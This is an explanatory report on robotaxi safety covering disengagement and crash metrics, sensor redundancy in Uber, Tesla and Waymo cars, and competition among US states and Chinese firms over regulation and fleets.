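Uber came close to admitting this in its 2018 safety report, where it conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". According to Business Insider, Uber's self-driving unit, like the rest of the industry, had believed that a car was smarter the more miles it drove without help. If managers concentrate on that figure, employees may feel pressure not to take control when they should. In *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, Templeton, who had previously advised the unit, also read the report as agreeing that pure disengagement counts can reward the wrong things.

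The admission is good evidence that the incentive existed, since Uber gained little by inventing it, but much weaker evidence that any driver acted on it. Business Insider's quotation does not describe a driver who held back from intervening, and the driver in Tempe was watching television rather than holding back to improve a statistic. In March 2017 the unit's drivers seem to have intervened readily. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who thought that they regularly did so out of caution.

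The pursuit of mileage is more firmly linked to a safety shortcut, since Uber said it cut its crews from two people to one partly to run more test cars. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that Robbie Miller, the manager who had warned Uber's executives before the crash, later argued that chasing total miles mainly makes the public less safe. By then he worked for a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, a rival approach.

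Uber promised better measures than miles and disengagements. Koopman, reviewing its plans in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), welcomed this and asked for data on how often safety drivers become distracted. Those data would have been useful to publish, because a company can improve the figure only by supervising its drivers better or giving them more rest, unless it fails to check for distraction, and Uber's managers mostly had not checked.

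### What replaced the reports

California abolished disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, was harsher, calling the measure "essentially worthless" in the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?*. Neither expert judgement rests on a statistical test of whether the figures predicted crashes.

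The DMV also acknowledged that companies and other interested parties had proposed the replacement, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. The old rule covered only failures and takeovers required for safety, but the DMV's statement describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones. Since the regulator misdescribed its own definition after 12 years, it is not surprising that companies applied it differently.

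By the end, the disengagement reports also left out most of the driving. They covered 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but not commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

Companies must now report their mileage and crashes in commercial service as well as in testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives the other measures as the department proposed them, and the legislature's briefing confirms that the final rules kept them:

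| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking, in testing only | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
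| Traffic violation | A police officer issues a notice to the company |

Under the new definition, a safety driver who takes over as a precaution no longer adds to the disengagement count, which removes much of the pressure Urmson described. But a system can drive dangerously without malfunctioning. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. It is unclear whether Cruise would have had to report a disengagement if a test driver had stopped that car.

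The braking measure has a more worrying weakness, because a company can improve its figure by making its cars brake more gently. Avoiding the pedestrian in San Francisco would have taken braking of about 5.1 m/s², just above the new threshold. On a faster road, a test car that braked correctly would have added an event to its company's record, while one programmed never to exceed 4.9 m/s² would have added no braking events, even when it braked too gently to avoid hitting someone. The DMV asks what triggered each event, so a careful official could separate necessary braking from false alarms, but a newspaper ranking the companies probably would not.

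Immobilisations are harder to hide, but the definition excludes stops that remote staff resolve with advice. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and city dispatchers spent up to 53 minutes on hold trying to get cars moved. According to the legislature's briefing, the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count as immobilisations.

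### Rides, cities and driverless miles

Companies now advertise paid rides, cities served and driverless miles. These measure a business better than disengagements did, since a company cannot sell half a million rides a week with a car that needs help every mile, but they are worse measures of safety. Waymo gave up rides when it stopped its freeway trips in November, but avoided losing rides in Austin by keeping its cars on the road at school times. A manager paid according to ride numbers would have been rewarded for the Austin decision, which was the wrong one.

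City counts are the easiest to inflate. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas before the pause, so two cities on its list could offer quite different services. Mileage totals can combine miles driven with and without an employee aboard, and Tesla's latest total may do this.

### Crash rates and Tesla's missing descriptions

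Crash rates are harder to manipulate, particularly when the company compares them with human crash rates on the same streets. Suppose people crash five times per million miles in a suburb and 20 times in a city, and a company's cars crash half as often in both places. If the company splits its driving evenly between the two, its cars crash 6.25 times per million miles. If it does 90 percent of its driving in the suburb, that rate falls to 3.25, which looks like a large improvement. But the human rate for the same mix also falls, from 12.5 to 6.5, so the company's cars still crash half as often as human drivers.

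Other people, such as the police and the other driver, also have evidence of a crash, whereas only the company knows about most disengagements. A company can still choose a favourable baseline, and the injury rate Waymo uses for human drivers is about two and a half times the one in the IIHS study. Comparing crash rates is also slow. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* explains that RAND's research on safety measures, which Uber supported, distinguishes "lagging" measures such as collisions from "leading" ones such as obeying traffic laws. Waymo's freeway problems show why regulators need both. Nobody was hurt when its cars drove through construction zones this autumn, so its excellent crash average could not have revealed the danger that led to California's ban.

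To interpret a crash count, readers also need a description of each crash, like the written accounts in federal reports that the IIHS researchers relied on. While Tesla kept its accounts confidential, readers could see that one of its robotaxis had crashed, but often not whether it had hit another car or been hit while waiting at a light. In most of the accounts Tesla eventually released, its software did not appear to be at fault, so the secrecy had probably made its record look worse than it was.

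California's new reporting rules will do little to fill the remaining gap in Tesla's mileage figures, because the company's driverless robotaxis carry passengers in Texas.

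## Did cheaper sensors and less backup hardware reduce safety?

Uber, Tesla and Waymo have all put fewer sensors on newer cars than on older ones. Fewer sensors make a car cheaper, but they can also leave the software without a backup when one fails.

### What redundancy does

Redundancy means having a backup for each function the car needs to operate safely. In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for almost everything. A driverless car needs a second means of braking and steering, a second power supply and a second computer, so that it can still stop safely if one fails. Waymo kept backup steering and braking when it reduced its sensors, according to Automotive Dive. Pony.ai's newest Toyota also has redundant control systems, which Toyota designed into the car from the start (Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026)).

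Sensors can back each other up in the same way. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either one detects somebody. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one encounter in a million.

Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's misses comes from a condition that blinds both at once. A low sun can do this to two cameras facing the same way. The chance that both miss becomes

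0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. A third camera facing the same way would hardly help, because the sun would blind it too. A radar would help a great deal, because glare does not affect it.

Safety also depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for every false alarm from either one. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle has fewer false alarms, but it misses a pedestrian whenever either sensor does, about twice in 1,000 encounters. A second sensor therefore makes the car safer only if the software can tell which one is right when their readings differ.

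### Uber goes from seven lidars to one

Uber made its largest cut when it replaced its Ford Fusion test cars with Volvo SUVs. The table compares the numbers Uber gave Reuters, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018), with those in the NTSB report on the Tempe crash.

| Sensor | Ford, Uber's count | Volvo, Uber's count | Volvo, NTSB's count |
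|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Radar | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera | 20 | 7 | 11 |

The NTSB counted four cameras for close-range views, which probably explains why the camera counts differ. Waymo's cars had six lidars at the time and General Motors' had five.

A single lidar on the roof of a tall SUV cannot detect low objects close to the car. Velodyne, which made the lidar, acknowledged a blind spot of roughly three metres around the vehicle, and its president, Marta Hall, said a car needs side lidars to avoid pedestrians, especially at night. Velodyne had an interest in selling more lidars, but Raj Rajkumar, a self-driving researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and former Uber employees also described the blind spot. One former employee recalled a test in late 2016 in which a Volvo failed to detect a delivery truck's lowered tailgate lift and nearly hit it at 35 miles an hour.

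Uber relied more on radar to make up for having fewer lidars. The car also had 12 ultrasonic sensors with a range of five metres, mainly for lane changes, parking and picking up passengers. Uber would not tell Reuters why it had cut the number of lidars. One former employee said the company thought it "overdid it" on the Fords, and others described a rush to get more cars driving more miles. Nobody quoted in the article gave the price of lidar as the reason.

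The blind spot almost certainly did not contribute to Elaine Herzberg's death. Radar detected her about 350 feet away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. At 44 miles an hour, the Volvo covered three metres in about 0.15 seconds, so it could not have avoided her by the time she was close enough for the blind spot to matter. The system reported no sensor failures on the trip.

More lidars might have helped the software label the pedestrian correctly, since the data it kept reclassifying came mostly from lidar. But in its diagram of the Ford, Uber described the extra units as an aid to detecting nearby and small obstacles, so they would probably have added little at the distances where the software needed to recognise her. The missing backup that mattered in Tempe was Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that switching it off without fully replacing it had "removed a layer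 of safety redundancy".

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting front radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, which left only the cameras. People drive using their eyes, and engineers designed roads, signs and traffic lights for people. Cameras around a car cover every direction at once, without a human driver's lapses of attention. If they already capture enough information to drive well, the remaining problem is interpreting it. Sawyer Merritt, a prominent Tesla supporter, wrote in a February 2026 post reproduced by Finviz that "the self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem."

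Other companies' failures support this. Uber's car detected Herzberg in time but misclassified her. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes despite having lidar and radar. Cameras are also cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it sells and learn from its customers' driving.

Elon Musk goes further and argues that radar made Teslas less safe. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He could be right. Suppose the cameras miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times and a crude radar misses it once in 50. A car that brakes only when both detect an obstacle will miss about one in 48, far more than with cameras alone. A car that brakes when either detects one will brake for every false radar echo. To avoid both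 problems, Tesla would need software to determine when to ignore the radar, and it may reasonably have preferred to have its engineers work on the cameras instead.

But Musk conceded in the same exchange that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not answer that point. Waymo now uses such imaging radar. Some Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

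Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras can roughly match a human driver. In a talk covered in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he said that for a company aiming to do much better, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was nearly useless but lidar detected a pedestrian by the road. In another example, a branch stuck to a Waymo car where the wipers could not remove it, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

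Waymo selected these examples, which show that cameras sometimes fail when lidar works, but not how often a camera-only car would crash as a result. A robotaxi company can also keep its cars parked in fog, but it cannot do much about a sudden dust cloud or a low sun, so the car has to detect that it has lost visibility and stop safely.

### NHTSA's investigation of poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system detects when its cameras stop producing clear images. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it seeks a recall or closes the case. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

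NHTSA had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

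Tesla began updating its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer method, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

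In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more information, including everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why Tesla changed its warning of degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Electrek infers from the document's title that Tesla knew radar would have caught what the cameras missed. That may be right, but the title alone doesn't prove it, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published the document.

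Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars cannot show that cameras alone are more dangerous than cameras with radar, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also thinks crashes may be underreported because of limits in Tesla's data. The system under investigation requires a driver to supervise it, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to warn. But *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) notes that Tesla announced it was building its driverless system from this one. Unless Tesla has fixed it, a fault in detecting poor visibility would be more dangerous in a car with no driver.

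### Waymo's sixth generation

Waymo also uses fewer sensors than before, but it kept all three types. *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver* compares the new system with the old one.

| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29 | 13 |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 |
| Radar | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Most of the reduction is in cameras. Waymo (2026) says each new camera has 17 megapixels, so it needs fewer to see around the car than it would with 5- or 8-megapixel cameras. Its own chips now do work that used to require several components. Lidar and radar have become cheaper for the whole industry, partly because carmakers now fit lidar to ordinary cars. Waymo (2024) said it had removed sensors while "maintaining our safety-critical redundancies".

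A sharper camera can replace two weaker ones in good conditions, but mud on its lens will hide more of the scene. Waymo cleans the lenses automatically and also covers the cameras' view with short-range lidar. The lidar is a better backup than another camera, for the reason the probability example gives, but only a partial one, because it cannot read a traffic light's colour. Dolgov says that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", since each contributes something different to a single picture. A Waymo car that loses its cameras can probably get out of the way safely, but it could not go on driving normally.

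### What a cheaper car saves

Companies publish little about what their cars cost. Electrek, citing unnamed sources, reports that Waymo is close to building a complete car, with sensors and computers, for about $60,000. It estimates that a Tesla costs about $20,000 less, which implies roughly $40,000. Baidu said in 2024 that its RT6 would cost under $30,000, even with several lidars. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that the self-driving equipment on its seventh-generation cars cost 70 percent less than the previous generation's, but that figure doesn't give the price of the whole car.

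The RT6 is the cheapest of these cars and it has lidar, so low cost does not require giving up lidar. Chinese companies also pay less for the car itself, and announced prices may leave out some costs.

The next table shows the cost of a car per ride over five years of daily service, at Waymo's November rate of about 16 rides a day and at half that rate. The $150,000 car is a made-up example of an expensive early model.

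| Cost of the car | Per ride, at 16 rides a day | Per ride, at 8 rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.03 | $2.05 |
| $40,000 | $1.37 | $2.74 |
| $60,000 | $2.05 | $4.11 |
| $150,000 | $5.14 | $10.27 |

Borrowing the money at 10 percent interest would add about a third to each figure.

At 16 rides a day, Tesla's $20,000 advantage is worth 68 cents a ride, or about 3 percent of a $20 fare. If a safety driver costs $25 an hour and the car gives one ride an hour, removing the driver saves $25 a ride. A company under pressure to make money therefore has much more to gain by removing the driver early than by leaving off a lidar. Cheap sensors matter more in China, where fares are lower and companies compete on price.

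The saving looks larger to a company buying a whole fleet. Waymo would need about 15,500 more cars to reach its goal of 20,000, and saving $20,000 on each would come to $310 million. But a single bad crash can offset some of that. Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged, as much as it would have saved by cutting $20,000 from each of 400 to 600 cars.

Tesla's decision makes more financial sense for the cars it sells to the public than for robotaxis. For a carmaker that sells 1.5 million cars a year, adding $1,000 of sensors to each costs $1.5 billion a year, and most buyers will never use the car as a robotaxi. Tesla also removed radar four years before it carried its first robotaxi passenger, so the robotaxi race can explain at most part of that choice.

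### Telling a saving from a shortcut

A company has made technical progress if it can show, before it removes a part, that the remaining hardware does the same job in the same conditions. The best evidence would be dated, side-by-side tests of the old and new designs, including tests in glare, fog and dust and with one sensor blocked. Comparing the designs' crashes per mile on the same streets afterwards would show whether the tests missed anything. Another useful fact is whether the company kept a safety driver, or stayed out of bad weather, until it had those results.

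Waymo did much of this. When it presented the new system in August 2024, it had driven it for thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. It started driverless trips only in February 2026, carrying employees and their guests while the older cars continued to serve the public. But it had also predicted that the new system would be ready for driverless operation in about half the usual time. Its published safety record does not yet prove much about the new hardware, because Waymo drove nearly 200 million of its 271 million miles before those trips began.

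Uber's cut in lidars looks more like a shortcut. The near miss with the truck suggests that radar did not reliably detect what the missing lidars would have detected, and Uber went on to build its test fleet around the Volvo. Safety drivers limited the danger as long as they paid attention.

The most important evidence on Tesla may be in documents that NHTSA has requested. The agency asked the company to provide, by 12 August 2026, any tests of the system in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 switch to cameras. If the tests show that the cameras did as well in fog and glare without radar as with it, Musk had good grounds for removing it. If Tesla ran no such tests, or ran them and the cameras did worse, it removed a safeguard before it had a replacement.

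## Does competition between states and cities weaken oversight?

NHTSA can demand Tesla's test results because the federal government regulates vehicle design in the United States. But states decide whether Tesla may carry passengers in Austin or San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and some have competed for robotaxi companies by requiring little of them.

### Who regulates a robotaxi

NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles, while states license drivers, register cars and write traffic laws. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) explains that a state may not set a different standard for something a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers how well software drives. States have therefore treated the software more like a driver than like a brake or an airbag, and each sets its own conditions for allowing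 it on the road.

Companies don't have to follow federal advice unless a rule requires it. In December 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation warned that driverless cars might fail at junctions where the traffic lights were out. A year later, Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco.

Cities generally have only the powers their state allows them. Texas bars its cities from regulating self-driving cars, and when California let Cruise expand in San Francisco, the city could object but couldn't block it.

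A company that dislikes one state's conditions can go to another. This is easiest during testing, because the cars can be moved by truck and the engineers can stay where they are. A paid service is harder to move, since it needs depots, staff and many people who want rides.

### Uber leaves California for Arizona

In December 2016, Uber was running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing. It refused to apply for one, arguing that the rules did not cover cars that needed a person's constant attention. This argument had some basis in the state's definition, which covered cars able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. But Uber's reading would have exempted almost any test car with a safety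 driver, which is the kind of car a testing permit is for.

On 21 December, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. It said it had issued them improperly because the cars had not been marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*).

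Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber's self-driving cars to the state. He said in a statement, "California may not want you, but we do", and also called California's rules "over-regulation" and described his own policy as "about economic development" (Associated Press' *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). A spokesman for the mayor of Phoenix called it an "Uber-friendly city" (Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Leave Hometown for Warmer, and Friendlier Climates*).

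Arizona required very little. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised "no special permits or licensing required" and said self-driving cars needed only the same registration as any other vehicle. In 2015 Ducey had signed an executive order telling state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support" testing. The order also required proof of insurance and a licensed operator who could direct the car, but according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, those rules applied to pilot programmes on university campuses. The order set up an oversight committee to advise agencies on how best to advance testing.

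Fifteen months after the move, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. Ducey suspended the company's testing, though Uber had already stopped its cars. In May 2018, Uber dismissed 300 test drivers in Arizona (Pullen, 2018, *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*).

The NTSB listed the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" among the factors in the crash. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for a testing permit with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review each plan before the state grants the permit. It also criticised NHTSA for failing to lead. NHTSA had asked companies to publish safety assessments voluntarily, and by November 2019 only 16 had done so, according to Arizona Public Radio (2019).

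Arizona's policy was more than a year old when Uber's cars arrived, so the state did not drop a requirement to win them. But Ducey was using the lack of requirements to attract companies, which gave him a reason not to add any.

A Californian permit probably would not have saved Herzberg. Uber evidently got one later, since it filed a disengagement figure with the state for 2018, and California did not require a second person in the car. The application that the NTSB recommended would have been more likely to save her, because Uber would have had to explain how it meant to keep a lone safety driver attentive. Pennsylvania asked for something similar in July 2018, four months after the crash. Its guidance called for a second employee on roads with limits above 25 miles an hour, unless the company showed that it gave lone drivers extra training. Arizona had left safety to the companies, which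 did not all take equal care. Waymo also tested there under the light rules, without a comparable crash.

### Texas bars city rules, then adds its own

In June 2017 Texas passed a law, backed by carmakers, that explicitly allowed cars to drive with nobody inside. The Texas Tribune's *New law clears the way for driverless cars on Texas roads* (2017) described it as a signal to Google, Uber and carmakers that they were welcome. Texas law had not previously banned such cars, so the more important change was probably the ban on local rules. Under the law, no state agency, city or other local body may "impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of self-driving vehicles. Supporters said the law would give developers "regulatory certainty", according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization.

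Companies did not have to tell the state or its cities when they put driverless cars on the road, though Governing reported that the first version of the bill would have required them to.

In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times, because Texas bars local rules on self-driving cars.

By then Texas had decided to add requirements. A law passed in 2025 obliges companies to hold a state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, and the state has enforced it since 28 May 2026. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes what a company has to do. It fills in a form and accepts a written statement that its vehicles:

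- can obey traffic law
- carry a recording device
- have a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a safe state if that system fails
- have ordinary registration and title
- have insurance

It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation costs nothing and never expires.

No Texas official tests the cars. Tesla itself certified that its Model Ys could drive without a person, according to Electrek. By June another company, Avride, had authorisation for 317 cars. Even the application form had to pass a review by the Governor's Office, because its requirements "may affect competition" among companies in the state.

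Under the new system, Texas officials still have oversight they lacked before. They now know which companies are operating, take complaints from the public, and can restrict or revoke an authorisation. But the DMV says it is unlikely to act unless a car's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to. Before acting, it must give the company time to correct the problem. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days of the DMV's request for one, the company gets its authorisation back automatically.

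### California's stricter rules

California adopted new rules a month before the Texas system took effect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main requirements, including a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

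| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before a commercial driverless service | A form and a signed statement | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, 50,000 without one, and a safety case |
| Traffic violations | Police enforce the same laws as for human drivers | Police send the company a notice, and it must reply within 72 hours |
| Emergencies | The company files a plan for emergency crews | The company must answer crews within 30 seconds and direct cars to leave a closed zone within two minutes |
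| Limits on a company | Mainly after serious injury, or when it is likely | Limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather when public safety requires them |

Companies can meet the mileage requirement quickly. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would complete a 50,000-mile stage in 25 days, and Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about two hours. That is too few miles to show that a car is safer than a human driver, so the safety case and the power to impose limits matter much more than the mileage requirement.

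California is still Waymo's main market. About half of Waymo's fleet is in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which is far more cars than Texas had authorised for it in June. Waymo wants to reach a million rides a week and can hardly give up those two cities, so California can require a lot of the company before it would consider leaving.

California's decisions also affect other states. When it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. If companies and regulators were in a simple race to the bottom, Waymo would have shifted its freeway service to the states that still allowed it.

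### Where companies do follow the lighter rules

Tesla comes closest to repeating what Uber did. Musk had planned a large fleet for the San Francisco Bay Area, but in mid-2026 Electrek counted five active cars there, all with human drivers, while every driverless Tesla was in Texas. When Tesla began removing monitors from its cars in January, Texas did not yet require an authorisation. But Tesla is also based in Austin, which gave it another reason to start there.

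Trucks provide clearer evidence. Until April 2026, California banned self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. TuSimple was based in San Diego but made its driverless run in Arizona. California has lifted the ban and requires 500,000 test miles at each stage. The head of its DMV said the new rules would support the industry's growth, though the announcement does not list winning back truck companies as a goal. Even if that was a goal, California replaced its ban with a demanding permit instead of copying Texas.

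Some places are still negotiating the terms for admitting robotaxis. A bill before the council in Washington, DC, revised in November 2026, would cap each operator at 200 vehicles and set a deadline for wheelchair access. It would also let officials limit how many cars each remote worker handles, and give rideshare drivers the right to organise (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Washington can attempt this partly because it has no state government above it, although Congress could overrule it. The cap is well below the 500 or more cars Waymo runs in Phoenix, so a company with a national fleet target might send its cars elsewhere.

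On this evidence, competition between states has weakened oversight of testing more than oversight of large paid services. Texas tightened its regulation slightly as its fleets grew, but it still relies on companies to vouch for their own cars.

### Bills that would override the states

Many companies would prefer one national rule. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, Senator Ted Cruz argues that conflicting state laws have slowed the adoption of self-driving vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel approved by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, would require a safety case for each driving system but let the company certify it. States and cities could not then regulate vehicles covered by that safety case, although they might keep some power over cars already in use, according to a legal analysis cited by Smart Cities Dive (2026). Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two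 sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it. A trade group that represents Waymo backed the bill, and unions opposed it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

A federal law can set minimum requirements that states may exceed, or maximum requirements that they may not. A minimum would limit how far states could undercut one another. A maximum based on self-certification would bring the whole country close to the Texas system, and might take away the power California used against Waymo in November. Smith lists a dozen things the bill leaves unclear, including whether a state could still require a licence for the driving system, or manual controls that firefighters could use to move a stalled car. Supporters of a national rule often mention competition with China, but Smith points out that companies there have to negotiate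 with each city.

Congress has made more progress on trucks and buses. A House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require driverless trucks and buses to be at least as safe as vehicles with human drivers. It does not cover robotaxis. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes this committee vote, although its title suggests a vote by the full House. In mid-November the bill was still not law, and the committee's likely next chair said he would not start again from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

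San Francisco wants Congress to do more for a different reason, which is to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews. In July its leaders supported a bill that would set national standards to prevent this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026). The Trump administration was also working on federal requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

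### What a comparison between states could show

Smith defends differing state rules as "laboratories of democracy". Some companies chose California for certainty, others chose Texas for flexibility, and Waymo operates in both. In principle, regulators can watch the results and copy what works.

But the states do not record the same results. Texas does not ask applicants for the mileage and other figures that California now collects, and without mileage nobody can calculate each state's crash rate from the federal crash reports.

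Comparing states by their crash rates could also be misleading. The IIHS found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco. Arizona's lighter rules are unlikely to be the reason, because Waymo runs similar software in both cities and their streets are very different. Companies also choose where to operate. If the least prepared ones avoid California, its record will look good even if its rules have not improved anyone's driving, though Californians will still be safer without those companies.

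Small differences in crash rates between states would take a long time to detect. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If one state's rules reduced that rate by 20 percent, Waymo would have to drive about 260 million miles in each of two otherwise identical states before the difference could be distinguished from chance. It had driven 271 million miles in total by June 2026.

It would be better to follow one company through a change in the rules, such as the one in Texas in May, and compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets. This could show whether the cars block fewer junctions or clear emergency scenes faster, since such events are much more common than injuries. It would miss any benefit that crosses state lines. For example, when Waymo changes its software to satisfy California, its cars in Texas may improve too.

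## Competition among Chinese robotaxi firms and the 2026 licence freeze

Chinese cities compete for robotaxi companies much as American states do, but the national government can halt new permits in all of them at once. It reportedly did so in April 2026, after more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan.

### Fleets, fares and cash

| Company | Robotaxis | Reach in autumn 2026 | Next targets |
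|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 | 30 cities, including trials | Public rides in London in 2027 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 on 30 September | Four largest Chinese cities, Zagreb | 3,500 cars and 20 cities by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 on 31 October | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Zurich, Singapore | All of central Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and a launch in Madrid, by the end of 2026 |
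| XPeng | Not published | Licence for paid rides in Guangzhou | Launch in 2027 |
| Momenta | Not published | Test permits in Shenzhen and Germany | Not published |

XPeng, an electric carmaker, received its Guangzhou licence in October. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the last major test before full commercial approval. Momenta supplies self-driving software to carmakers.

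Fares in China are low, so a company needs many rides from each car. WeRide's cars in Guangzhou average 21 a day, compared with 16 or so for Waymo's, and WeRide says each car there now earns more than it costs to run. But WeRide earns very little in China. It reported third-quarter robotaxi revenue of just over 100 million yuan, with more than 90 percent from abroad, which leaves roughly 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) for China. At 21 rides a day and an assumed 20 yuan a ride, about 260 cars would bring in that much in a quarter, yet WeRide had some 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East. It may charge less than 20 yuan, or record only a share of each fare as revenue. Otherwise, most of those cars were not carrying paying passengers, and the size of the fleet is a poor measure of the size of the business.

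WeRide is also using up its money. Its cash and short-term investments fell from 7.13 billion yuan to 4.66 billion in nine months, according to a calculation in 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal iFeng. At that pace the rest would last about 17 months. WeRide's finance chief says the company has enough for more than four years. That could be true if much of the fall came from one-off spending, but the announcement did not include the operating cash flow needed to check this. Pony.ai had $1,154 million at the end of September and used $78 million in the quarter, a rate at which its money would last nearly four years.

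### Contracts abroad

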